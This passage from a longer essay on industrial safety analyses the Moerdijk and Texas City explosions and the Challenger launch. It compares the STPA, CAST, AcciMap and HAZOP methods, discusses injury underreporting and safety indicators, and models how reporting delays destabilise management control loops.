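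In five years, inspectors examined the plant's methods for identifying hazards only once, in 2011. They rated the methods "moderate" and did not check later whether they had improved. Between 2010 and 2014 they recorded one violation and reported several other shortcomings without classing them as violations. They could hardly have discovered an unknown chemical reaction, particularly with a safety report of about 1,000 pages to read, but they could have noticed that the work instructions did not follow Shell's own format, or that the crew lacked the required experience. After the explosion, judges found that Shell had not taken sufficient measures to prevent such an incident, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

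### Limits that never reached the control room

Some of the missing limits had existed at the design level and disappeared on the way down.

| | Design data | Work instructions, 2014 | On the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating rate | 30°C per hour | None | The crew and a process engineer agreed on 50°C per hour, and the actual rate went higher |
| Nitrogen flow | 475 kg per hour | None | 240 kg per hour |
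| Circulation of ethylbenzene before adding hydrogen | At least 6 hours | None | Heating began after about 45 minutes, and the explosion came before the hydrogen step |

Operators at Moerdijk wrote the 2014 instructions by adapting those of 2011, which earlier operators had adapted from those of 2007. They did not use the designers' manual because they found it too detailed and hard to understand. At some point, people updating the instructions removed the nitrogen flow from the document to keep only what they thought essential. Staff at Shell Projects and Technology approved the 2014 version without restoring the limits.

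Copying the design data accurately would have corrected only part of the problem. Shell found after the accident that the reactor needed about 1,700 kg of nitrogen per hour to wet the pellets properly, and the designers' figure was only 28% of that. The designers needed reports from working plants to learn that their limit was wrong.

### The warning from Nanhai

Such a report could have come from Shell's Nanhai plant in China, where a reactor of the same design had a runaway during heating in 2010. Its temperature rose hundreds of degrees above the design temperature of the Moerdijk reactors. It did not explode, partly because the line to the flare opened early enough and the crew had circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it.

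The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and mainly recommended modifying the hydrogen system. Leveson asks whether Moerdijk's safety staff ever heard about the incident, and the Safety Board's report does not settle the question. If they did, they would have learned of a hydrogen problem, which would have given them no reason to doubt that ethylbenzene was harmless. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson writes that the change in the catalyst had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though Shell did not explain Nanhai that way at the time.

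Even so, the hydrogen explanation should not have reassured the designers. They had estimated that a runaway would peak at about 74°C, and a reactor of the same design had now become far hotter than that. Whatever had started the reaction, they needed to recalculate the relief valves and the emergency system. Moerdijk had also had a runaway in 1999, a month after the plant first started up, when staff added hydrogen too quickly. Shell fitted extra temperature safety devices but continued to say that a runaway could not happen in these reactors.

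The two possible failures at Moerdijk call for different remedies. If the news never arrived, Shell needed a better way to send incident reports between plants. If it arrived and changed nothing, more reports would not have helped, and someone needed to test the belief that ethylbenzene does not react with this catalyst. Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that could make them false. Under this method, any change of catalyst would have called for a new test, even if nobody suspected danger. But the method works only if someone notices the change, and the 2011 change was easy to miss.

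*Catalytic Processes Process Safety Requirements*, a 2018 abstract for a meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes how the presenter used the Moerdijk explosion as a reason to review the start-up procedures at other plants.

### How STPA looks for accidents in advance

CAST needs an accident to analyse. Leveson's method for finding hazards beforehand is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four steps:

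1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its controllers, actions and feedback.
3. Go through each control action and ask when it could be unsafe, using the four kinds above.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead a controller to act in that way.

Suppose an analyst had applied these steps to Unit 4800. The loss is injury to workers, and the hazard is a runaway reaction. One control action is heating the ethylbenzene. In the third step, the analyst would ask what happens if the operator heats it while the pellets are still dry. In the fourth, the analyst would ask why the operator might do this, and find that no instrument shows whether all the pellets are wet. A possible safeguard would be to block heating until the flow to both reactors had been steady for a set time.

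This is much easier to write after the explosion than before it. Engineers who believed that ethylbenzene was inert might have replied that heating dry pellets was harmless, and the analyst might have gone on to the next item. STPA leads the analyst to ask the question, but answering it still takes someone who knows the chemistry or is willing to test it. The analysis would at least have recorded the assumption.

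Analysts can use STPA before a detailed design exists, when it is still cheap to move a valve or add a sensor. Leveson reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less so in process plants.

### AcciMap and a comparison at Moerdijk

Rasmussen and Svedung's method, AcciMap, also covers several levels, from government down to equipment and surroundings. An analyst takes an accident, places the relevant decisions and events at their levels, and joins them with arrows from cause to effect. Rasmussen's diagram of the decisions behind the Zeebrugge capsizing works the same way. CAST is the closest of Leveson's methods to AcciMap, since STPA examines accidents that have not happened. An AcciMap of the Moerdijk accident might include an arrow from the missing heating limit to the crew's choice of 50°C per hour. An analyst using CAST would also ask what the crew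 knew and why that rate seemed safe to them.

In a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, four analysts compare their experience of applying different methods to Moerdijk. Frank Verschueren, who used AcciMap, found that it led him to look beyond the operators to managers and regulators but was little help with the sequence of events. He wondered whether it was a method or just a framework for deciding how far up to investigate. Another participant asked for a legend and the missing lines between boxes on Verschueren's chart.

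Leveson, who used CAST, acknowledged that it produces long analyses and many recommendations but no simple picture of what went wrong. She also claimed that it had provided much more useful information than other methods in dozens of earlier evaluations. Verschueren and Bert Wolting, who used a database method called Storybuilder, both wanted more proof. Wolting later concluded that the other methods gave readers an overview that was easier to understand, while CAST could offer a broader analysis if needed.

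### STPA and HAZOP at a fertiliser plant

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is the standard way to look for hazards in the process industry. A team works through the design and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the designers' intent, for example if there were no flow in a pipe. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most useful comparison between HAZOP and her own method, STPA. The study supports STPA.

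The study examined a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions, many of them about interlocks, alarms and procedures. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The team had missed the need to shut off a valve supplying seal gas whenever another unit, the methanator, tripped.

A separate team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the same system using only information from before the plant started up. Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve, but according to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections that followed it. The researchers found that HAZOP had inadequately addressed missing or unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, and operators'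 mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do. The STPA team had less than half as many people, less than half as much time and less knowledge of the system, though it could ask specific questions about it.

This is a good result for STPA, but the choice of plant favoured it. The fire had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that point. A fairer test would use plants chosen without regard to their accident records and count the hazards that STPA missed. Leveson does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so readers cannot tell whether the crucial one stood out or was hard to find in a list as long as HAZOP's. She also invented STPA, and she herself calls for more scientific comparisons.

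Because the comparison used one plant and one team per method, it also cannot show how much the result depended on the people involved. Leveson complains that many other comparisons set expert HAZOP teams against inexperienced STPA teams, who then perform STPA badly. If she is right, the outcome depends a great deal on who does the analysis. The Moerdijk exercise has the same limitation, since one analyst applied CAST and another applied AcciMap.

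Leveson's own analysis shows where two analysts might differ. She did not know whether the plant or head office had chosen the new catalyst, so she assigned the decision to the plant and told readers to move it up a level if that was wrong. She argues that such mistakes hardly matter because somebody should have had the responsibility. That is reasonable for a recommendation to test new catalysts, but less helpful to a company deciding which department should receive the laboratory budget. To find out how consistent the methods are, researchers would have to give the same accident to several analysts trained in one method, have them work separately, and compare their control structures as well as their recommendations.

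## Why reports to the upper levels can mislead

The managers at Moerdijk knew how many leaks their plant had, and the number reassured them. Their case shows that a controller can have information and still misjudge the danger. Rasmussen claims that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, by which he means that information must reach the people in charge and that they must be able to compare it with the limits they are meant to enforce. For example, a manager who must keep a reactor below a certain pressure learns little from a monthly count of minor injuries.

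A measuring channel can fail in several ways. People may measure the wrong quantity, or a working defence may hide a broken one. Staff may withhold or soften a report, or someone may leave out the warning when summarising it. A warning may also arrive intact but have no effect.

### What an accident-free record shows

Counting accidents is a sensible way to manage only some hazards. Rasmussen notes that small accidents at work, such as falls, are frequent enough for a company to measure its safety directly by the number of injuries. For hotel fires and train collisions, designers learn mainly by investigating the latest disaster. Accidents such as nuclear meltdowns must be so rare that engineers cannot base their designs on past accidents and must rely on predictive models.

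A short calculation shows how little an accident-free record proves about the rarest accidents. Suppose they happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per plant-year. The probability of seeing none in n plant-years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 50 accident-free plant-years, the true rate could be as high as one accident in about 17 plant-years. Demonstrating a rate below one in 10,000 plant-years takes about 30,000 accident-free plant-years. A hundred similar plants would need 300 years to accumulate them, and the calculation assumes a constant accident rate, which would not hold for nearly that long.

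Managers also can't easily tell from a count of disasters that a plant has become more dangerous. If a company has five refineries, each with a true rate of one disaster in 10,000 years, the chance of no disaster in the next decade is 99.5%. If every refinery becomes ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 95%. By contrast, a site with 2,000 employees and one injury a year per 100 employees would average 20 injuries a year. If the rate doubled, its managers would probably notice within a year.

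The injury rate is an unreliable guide to the risk of disaster, because the same failures only sometimes cause both injuries and disasters. Handrails and safety harnesses, for example, reduce falls but do not affect whether a level gauge works. The oil industry therefore distinguishes personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and similar harm to individual workers, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material.

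### How a working defence hides a broken one

Rasmussen points out that when there are several defences against an accident, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold. The people who neglected it see no consequence, and, as at Zeebrugge, people elsewhere don't know that their own safety margin has shrunk.

Suppose a dangerous disturbance occurs once a month and three independent defences each fail to stop it one time in a hundred. The plant needs its second defence about once in eight years and its third about once in 800. With all three working, an accident would occur on average once in roughly 83,000 years. With the second and third broken, the average falls to about eight years. Even then, the plant has a 55% chance of running for five years without an accident, and its production figures will look the same throughout. As with the unobservable relief valve, the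 fault is hidden, and here the first defence's regular successes also make the plant look safe.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the start-up procedure. At 13:04 the liquid stood at 158 feet in the 170-foot (52-metre) tower, but the control computer indicated 7.9 feet. The level gauge had shown the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The screen operators were watching showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it.

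The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves below. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. The drum was too small, so liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which a pickup truck with its engine running probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors, who were working in and around temporary trailers as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum.

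The false level reading was the simplest kind of broken measuring channel. Staff had reported faults in the level gauge, in the sight glass that could have been used to check it, and in a pressure control valve, and managers knew about all three before the start-up. The operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, so they were probably tired when they had to judge whether the reading made sense.

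In March 2004, a ruptured pipe at the refinery caused a fire costing $30 million, and in May a contractor died in a fall. In July, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers. BP's formula for the injury rate counted a death the same as an injury, so the three deaths barely affected it. The rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003–2004, and BP raised the bonuses despite the deaths.

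The refinery did collect figures on process safety. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same two years, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. These figures had no weight in managers' performance contracts. The site's behavioural safety programme produced 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004, but observers seldom looked at the process equipment.

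The regulator also missed process hazards. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and rarely carried out comprehensive inspections of process safety. It had visited Texas City mainly after deaths. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 violations of the most serious kind.

Many people, including staff and auditors, had described the danger correctly. The table shows what happened to six of their warnings, or records that could have served as warnings, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

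| Warning | How far it got | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| In over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups in five years, liquid rose above the gauge's range | The control computer's records | Operators did not report it, and managers did not review the records |
| Eight earlier releases from the same drum and stack | Five entered a database as environmental releases, and three entered none | BP investigated two as safety incidents, and the stack stayed |
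| A 2002 study raised concern about a major accident after more than 80 releases in two years | Executives in London | Spending went mainly to docks, tanks and utilities, and hardly to the process units |
| A 2003 audit found the refinery's equipment in poor condition | The site's director, who noted that many of the findings had appeared before | The response did little about the deficiencies |
| A survey in late 2004 found exceptional fear of a catastrophe | Site managers, then two vice presidents in February 2005 | Executives praised the site's efforts |
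| A 2005 plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12–18 months | The site's own business plan, dated 15 March | The explosion came eight days later |

Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery and interviewed 112 people. Workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Managers could be judged by injuries that happened during their tenure, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might not appear until someone else was in charge. The consultants had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. They had quickly obtained information that the refinery's normal reporting had not.

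Safety information was lost as BP's refinery reports were summarised for the group chief executive. Each refinery was supposed to send the chief executive an annual safety report. In practice, the refining vice president's staff combined the reports into one document for the managers of the refining and marketing business, who then compiled another for the chief executive. In October 2004 the head of that business watched a presentation that included photographs of the dead. Yet the business's report to the chief executive for that year described "real advancements" in safety and mentioned neither the three deaths nor the three major accidents.

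A summary can mislead even when its figures are accurate. Suppose one of five refineries goes from 400 leaks a year to 600, while each of the others goes from 400 to 340. The total falls by 2%, from 2,000 to 1,960, which hides the 50% rise at one refinery. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, found that BP dropped the figures for individual refineries before information reached the head of its refining business.

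The Baker panel could not determine whether executives never received the information that pointed to trouble at particular refineries, or received it and did not respond effectively. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has evidence for the second explanation. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the Board's investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The injury rate, a poor measure, not only failed to warn them but also led them to discount warnings they already had.

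These warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. Large refineries constantly receive critical audits, and the Baker panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, only one of which had exploded. Nobody could have predicted from this evidence when an explosion would happen or which tower would be involved. Executives could still have decided that the gauges should work before a start-up. To do so, they only had to stop treating the injury rate as evidence that the process was safe.

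### The Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, but rubber stiffens in the cold. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The next morning a joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

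NASA had been inspecting the O-rings from recovered boosters for years, so it had feedback on the right quantity. But those comparing temperatures looked mostly at the flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) added the undamaged flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data.

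In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same record to estimate that the chance of catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate extends the pattern 22 degrees below any earlier flight, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but waiting for a warmer day was clearly better.

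The commission also found that the senior officials who made the final decision did not know that the contractor had first advised against launching or that there had been recent trouble with the joints. The managers below them had heard the objection and regarded it as settled.

### Injuries and concerns that staff do not report

Even a company that counts the right events depends on people to report them. In *Organizational injury rate underreporting*, Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti (2008) compared the injuries in 38 construction contractors' official logs with medical claims from a shared insurance scheme. The logs recorded 3.11 injuries per 100 workers, but based on the claims they should have recorded 10.90. The researchers also surveyed 1,390 of the contractors' employees. Companies whose employees rated the safety climate as poor had left out 81% of eligible injuries,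 compared with 47% at companies with a good climate.

Differences in underreporting can reverse a comparison between two companies. If both actually have 10 injuries per 100 workers, the one with the poor safety climate will report about 2 and the other about 5. A regulator who inspects the company with the higher count will visit the wrong one. The study covered only construction contractors, so the percentages may not apply to refineries, but an error that makes companies with a poor safety climate look safer is troubling for anyone who ranks workplaces by reported injuries.

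Glenn Pransky and colleagues found an even larger gap among 98 industrial workers in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999). Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% said that such a problem had kept them off work or led to restrictions on what they could do. Their reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal, managers' failure to respond to earlier reports, and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. Many of the problems were aches that had built up gradually, which are easier to leave unreported than a broken arm.

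People keep quiet about concerns as well as injuries. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important issue with a superior. The issues ranged well beyond safety. For *Silence That May Kill*, Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote (2012) asked 1,751 airline crew members about times they had thought safety required them to speak up. They had stayed silent in about half of these cases, even though airlines have trained crews to speak up for decades. Both studies rely on memory, and people may remember silences they regret better than routine remarks that a superior accepted.

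Texas City had both problems. One risk listed in its 2005 business plan was that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Employees told the Telos consultants that they felt blamed when they were hurt. Reporting also achieved little, since by the end of 2004 the site had completed only 33% of the actions arising from its process safety investigations. The Baker panel thought BP's management system had probably led staff to underreport incidents and near misses across its US refineries.

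A bonus for few injuries rewards people for hiding injuries as well as preventing them. After the fire of March 2004, BP's own investigators concluded that the refinery's incentives might encourage people to conceal mistakes. The best direct evidence is more mixed. *Safety, incentives, and the reporting of work-related injuries among union carpenters* (Hester Lipscomb and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters and found that reporting was 50% less prevalent where employers disciplined injured workers. Apart from discipline, it found minimal evidence that safety incentive programmes were associated with reporting.

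Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't separate the effect of punishing injured workers from other ways the same employers may discourage reports. It also covered the apprentices' own rewards, whereas at Texas City managers' pay depended partly on the figures as well. Managers have more ways than apprentices to influence a count, such as disputing whether an injury qualifies. So there is a fairly strong case against punishing people who get hurt, but only a weak one against every prize for a safe month. Linking executives' pay to injury counts is a poor idea even if everyone reports honestly, because it directs executives' attention to the wrong hazard.

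### Better measurements and their limits

The Baker panel recommended that BP use both lagging and leading indicators of process safety. A lagging indicator records something that has already gone wrong, such as a leak or a near miss. A leading indicator shows whether people are maintaining the defences, for example by tracking the share of safety-critical instruments tested on time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also called for new indicators, better incident reporting and an additional BP board director with expertise in process safety.

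Leveson doubts the value of leaks, the industry's favourite indicator, and writes that they would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. The Moerdijk accident fits her view, because leaks there were falling. The Texas City explosion appears to contradict it, because losses of containment there rose by 52% in two years. A leak did not cause that explosion, but poor maintenance probably explains both some of the leaks and the faulty instruments on the tower. Leaks can therefore warn of deteriorating equipment, but not of a chemical reaction that nobody has thought of.

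Leading indicators can also mislead, because people can satisfy them on paper without doing the work. The Texas City refinery's process safety manager believed that the completion rate for safety tasks fell because BP had removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. That suggests the bonus had raised the recorded rate, but it isn't clear how much more work was done. Staff at the refinery ticked off steps in the start-up procedure that they had not carried out, and certified an outdated version of the procedure as current. Some of the tasks counted in the 95% completion rate for 2002 may also have been recorded but not done.

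**Near-miss reporting.** Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more to learn from. Investigators cite the Texas City refinery's earlier start-ups as an example. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA receives confidential reports instead of the aviation regulator, so that people are less afraid of being punished. The regulator will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The reports are useful for finding hazards but can't measure how common they are, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. Near-miss reports may rise because danger has increased or because people have more trust in the system. Reports alone are also not enough. At Texas City, BP investigated only two of the eight earlier releases as safety incidents, and the stack was still there in 2005.

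Testing the defences directly does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, and it can overcome much of the difficulty with rare events. Rasmussen notes that engineers can verify each defence separately during operation, even if the combined failure is too rare to observe. Suppose a dangerous disturbance occurs once a year and causes an accident only if two independent defences both fail. If each fails one time in a hundred, the rate is one accident in 10,000 years. By the same 3/n rule, about 300 successful tests of each defence would support the one-in-a-hundred figure, so 600 tests in total could provide much of the evidence that would otherwise require 30,000 accident-free plant-years.

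If 5% of the failures of one defence also disable the other, the accident rate is nearly six times as high as it would be if the two failed independently, and testing each defence separately will not reveal the connection. Shared causes are common in practice. On the Texas City tower, the level gauge, the sight glass and the high-level alarm were all defective on the same day, at a refinery that had neglected maintenance for years. Testing therefore has to cover shared causes as well as individual faults, for instance by checking whether one overworked crew maintains all the instruments.

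Leveson would also base leading indicators on the design assumptions that she wants companies to record and watch. In its hazard analysis, the Texas City refinery had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible. A simple indicator based on that assumption would have been the number of start-ups in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range. There were many such start-ups, and the first would have called for a review. The control computer was already recording the data, so the indicator would have cost little.

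The proposal is well reasoned, but it has much less evidence behind it than its author's hazard analysis. A refinery's designers may have made thousands of assumptions, and somebody has to decide which to monitor. An indicator also needs an agreed response. BP already required a safety review before start-up, which would have cleared nonessential people from the area around the unit, but managers at Texas City did not carry it out.

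## What delay does to a control loop

A controller can have accurate information about a problem and still act too late. At Moerdijk, the reactor pressure rose much faster than the emergency system could lower it. Higher levels of control usually respond even more slowly. At Texas City, the results of the staff survey reached two vice presidents only weeks before the explosion.

Delay is the time between a change in the process and the effect of the controller's response to it. Delay can make a response wrong, because the process may have changed again by the time the response takes effect. A manager who reacts strongly to a six-month-old problem may cause the opposite problem.

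### Five delays between a problem and its correction

Suppose a company tolerates 200 overdue safety inspections at a large plant because staff can inspect some of the equipment only during a shutdown. The backlog rises to 300, and head office pays for more inspectors. Five delays occur between the rise and the correction.

| Delay | At the plant | Average length | Engineering counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
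| Noticing | Staff count the overdue inspections every three months | 1.5 months | Sampling interval |
| Reporting | Two offices compile the figures for head office | 0.5 months | Dead time |
| Deciding | The request waits for a budget meeting | 1 month | Dead time |
| Acting | The company hires inspectors | 2 months | Dead time |
| Taking effect | The inspectors learn the plant and gradually reach full speed | 1 month | Time constant |

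The engineering terms come from Leveson, who explains that lags limit how quickly and fully a controller can correct a disturbance. Dead time is the wait before equipment responds to a command. A time constant describes how quickly a process responds once it starts to change. In the simplest case, the process completes 63% of its change after one time constant and 95% after three. A sampling interval is the time between readings. Leveson does not list the time spent reporting and deciding, but it acts like dead time because nothing changes at the plant while the company waits.

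Separating the delays shows which ones are worth shortening. If staff counted the backlog every month, the average wait before anyone noticed a change would fall from 1.5 months to half a month. Better reporting software could save at most half a month. Some delays are hard to see. Head office knows when its budget meetings are, but not how long a supervisor hesitated before passing on a bad figure. Leveson notes that a controller may have to infer such delays.

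### How strongly a controller can respond

The five delays add up to six months. Treating them as a single delay, τ, is a simplification, because new inspectors do some useful work while they are learning. Let x be the gap between the backlog and the target of 200. Each month, head office pays for enough extra work to remove a fraction k of the gap in its latest information. This fraction is the gain. If the backlog falls below 200, head office cuts inspections by the same rule. The gap then changes at the rate

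x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

Without the delay, the gap would shrink smoothly to zero at any gain. To see what the delay does, try a solution of the form x = e^(st). If s is real and negative, the gap dies out smoothly. If s is complex, the gap swings from one side of zero to the other. Substituting the solution and writing z for sτ gives

z·e^z = −kτ

so only the product of gain and delay matters. For real z, the lowest possible value of z·e^z is −1/e, at z = −1. A real solution therefore exists only if kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37. At any higher value, the gap overshoots zero.

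The swings stay the same size if s is purely imaginary, s = iω. The equation then requires cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k·sin(ωτ). The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2, which makes kτ = π/2, about 1.57. The swings die out if kτ is below this value and grow if it is above. At this value, a full swing takes four times the delay, or two years in the example.

With a six-month delay, the gap dies out only if the gain is below 0.26 per month, and does so without overshoot only if the gain is at most 0.061 per month. The next table shows the backlog at four gains, assuming it had stood at 300 for at least six months before head office responded.

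| Gain per month | First low point | Next peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | None; the backlog is 234 after one year and 208 after two | None |
| 0.12 | 178 in month 15 | 205 in month 32 |
| 0.25 | 100 in month 10 | 294 in month 22 |
| 0.30 | 70 in month 9 | 357 in month 21 |

At a gain of 0.25, the plant completes 25 extra inspections a month and reaches its target after four months. But head office still sees a backlog of 300, so it keeps paying for the extra work. When reports of a low backlog arrive, head office cuts inspections, and by month 22 the backlog is almost as large as it was at the start.

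Letting the backlog fall below 200 costs money but does not endanger anyone. The danger comes when it rises again. The no-overshoot limit is therefore stricter than this plant needs. With a gain of 0.12, the backlog reaches 200 in month 9 and later rises only slightly above that target. With the more cautious gain, it would still be at 248 in month 9. A tank has less room for overshoot if overflowing and running dry are both dangerous.

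### Hazards that grow by themselves

Overdue inspections do not multiply by themselves, but a fire or a runaway reaction can. If the hazard grows at a rate g, the equation becomes

x′(t) = g·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

On the border between shrinking and growing swings, g = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ), so tan(ωτ) = ω/g. The tangent of an angle between zero and π/2 is larger than the angle itself, so ω/g must be larger than ωτ, which requires gτ to be less than 1. If gτ is 1 or more, no gain will bring the hazard under control.

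A fire that doubles in size every ten minutes has a growth rate of about 0.069 per minute. A commander who sends crews in proportion to the fire's last reported size cannot control it if the delay is longer than about 14 minutes, no matter how many crews are available. With a delay of about seven minutes, control is possible only if the gain is between 0.5/τ and 1.27/τ, where τ is the delay. A commander who predicts where the fire will spread can do better than these limits.

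Flach and colleagues similarly write that long delays leave a very narrow range of stable gains. They recommend small, tentative actions, except that a crisis may call for larger ones. This exception is essential for a hazard that grows by itself, because a response that is too weak fails as surely as one that is too strong.

### The gap that steady drift leaves

Conditions can also worsen at a steady rate, for example because cost pressure keeps the maintenance budget slightly too small. Suppose that each month r more inspections become overdue than staff complete:

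x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ) + r

The gap stops changing when k·x = r, so it settles at r/k. It can't close completely, because head office pays for extra work only while there is a gap. At the no-overshoot limit, k is 1/(eτ), and the standing gap is eτr. With a six-month delay, that is about 16r, so one extra overdue inspection a month leaves the backlog permanently about 16 above its target, and five a month leave it about 82 above.

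A stronger response reduces the standing gap. At a gain of 0.25, five extra overdue inspections a month would leave a gap of only 20, but any disturbance would cause swings that take years to fade. Shortening the delay is better, because if the company halves it, head office can double the gain and so halve the standing gap without making the loop any less stable.

Flach and colleagues cite the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that policy makers facing complex problems should usually proceed by small trials and corrections, or "muddling through". They consider this approach wise for top management and regulators, who wait a long time to see the results of their decisions. Small steps avoid large swings, but they also let a larger gap persist under steady drift.

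**Integral action.** Engineers usually remove a standing gap by making the controller respond to the sum of past gaps as well as the latest one. In the example, head office would go on adding permanent inspectors while the backlog was above 200, and would keep them after it returned to 200. The gap can then settle only at zero, because any other gap would continue to change the sum and therefore the number of inspectors.

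This repair is slow. Let m be the number of inspections per month that head office adds for each inspection-month of accumulated gap. If m is 0.004 and five extra inspections become overdue each month, the accumulated gap has to reach 5/0.004 = 1,250 inspection-months before the added inspections offset them. That equals an excess of 50 overdue inspections lasting 25 months.

Integral action also makes the loop less stable. The swings stay the same size when k = ω·sin(ωτ) and m = ω²·cos(ωτ). At a gain of 0.061 and a delay of six months, they grow if m is above about 0.0088. Even a smaller m causes overshoot if the backlog rose only once, with no continuing drift, because the company hires permanent inspectors while the backlog is high and dismisses them only after it has spent some time below the target. If the sum keeps growing during a hiring freeze, the company hires too many people when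 the freeze ends. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by stopping the sum while the controller cannot act.

**Counting corrections under way.** Head office can also subtract the corrections it has already started. If the latest report shows 100 too many overdue inspections, and the company has since arranged 70 extra ones, it needs to arrange only 30 more. If head office predicts the effect of these corrections accurately, it can correct a one-off gap at any gain without overshoot. Under steady drift, the gap settles at r(1/k + τ), because head office still cannot see the drift of the past six months. At a gain of 1 per month, that is 7r, less than half of the 16r that simple feedback leaves at its no-overshoot limit.

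### When upper levels change targets too soon

So far head office has controlled the backlog itself. Suppose instead that it sets a target, T, and plant managers adjust the backlog, y, to meet it. The plant closes the difference between its backlog and the target at a rate a. Head office adjusts the target at a rate b, according to how far the backlog is from the 200 it wants. Leaving out reporting delays,

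y′ = a(T − y) and T′ = −b(y − 200)

If x is the gap y − 200, these equations combine into x″ + a·x′ + ab·x = 0. The solution avoids overshoot only if a² is at least 4ab, which means a must be at least 4b, so the plant has to adjust at least four times as fast as head office. If the plant's time constant is three months, head office's should be at least a year.

If head office and the plant work at the same speed and start from 300, the backlog falls to 184 before it recovers. If head office is four times as fast, the backlog falls to 156 and then rises to 220. Head office mistakes an unfinished response for an inadequate one and keeps tightening the target. These swings eventually fade, but dead time can make them grow, so a factor of four is a minimum. For this reason, engineers who place one control loop inside another generally make the inner one several times faster.

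Results are also hard to interpret if head office changes the target before they arrive. If reports take six months and head office sets a new target every three months, each report describes work done under a target since replaced twice. Head office may credit the latest target with an improvement that an earlier one caused. The plant may also hire contractors to meet one target and dismiss them because of the next, spending money without reducing the backlog.

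The mismatch between legislation and technology can be much larger. Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that US regulators typically needed 6–10 years to develop adequate prescriptive rules, citing a 1996 work by Baram. In 2004, Leveson wrote that new technologies reached the market in two to three years and might be obsolete in five. Both estimates are old, but together they suggest that a detailed rule could arrive after the equipment it was meant for had become obsolete.

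Rasmussen describes the "general duty clause" in US law as a response to this problem. It requires every employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The law sets a goal that changes slowly, and each company works out the details, which change quickly. Rasmussen also reports public concern that such general rules are too loose and hard to enforce. General rules avoid the delay of writing detailed ones, but they leave inspectors without a specific limit to check.

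### Where the equation misdescribes organisations

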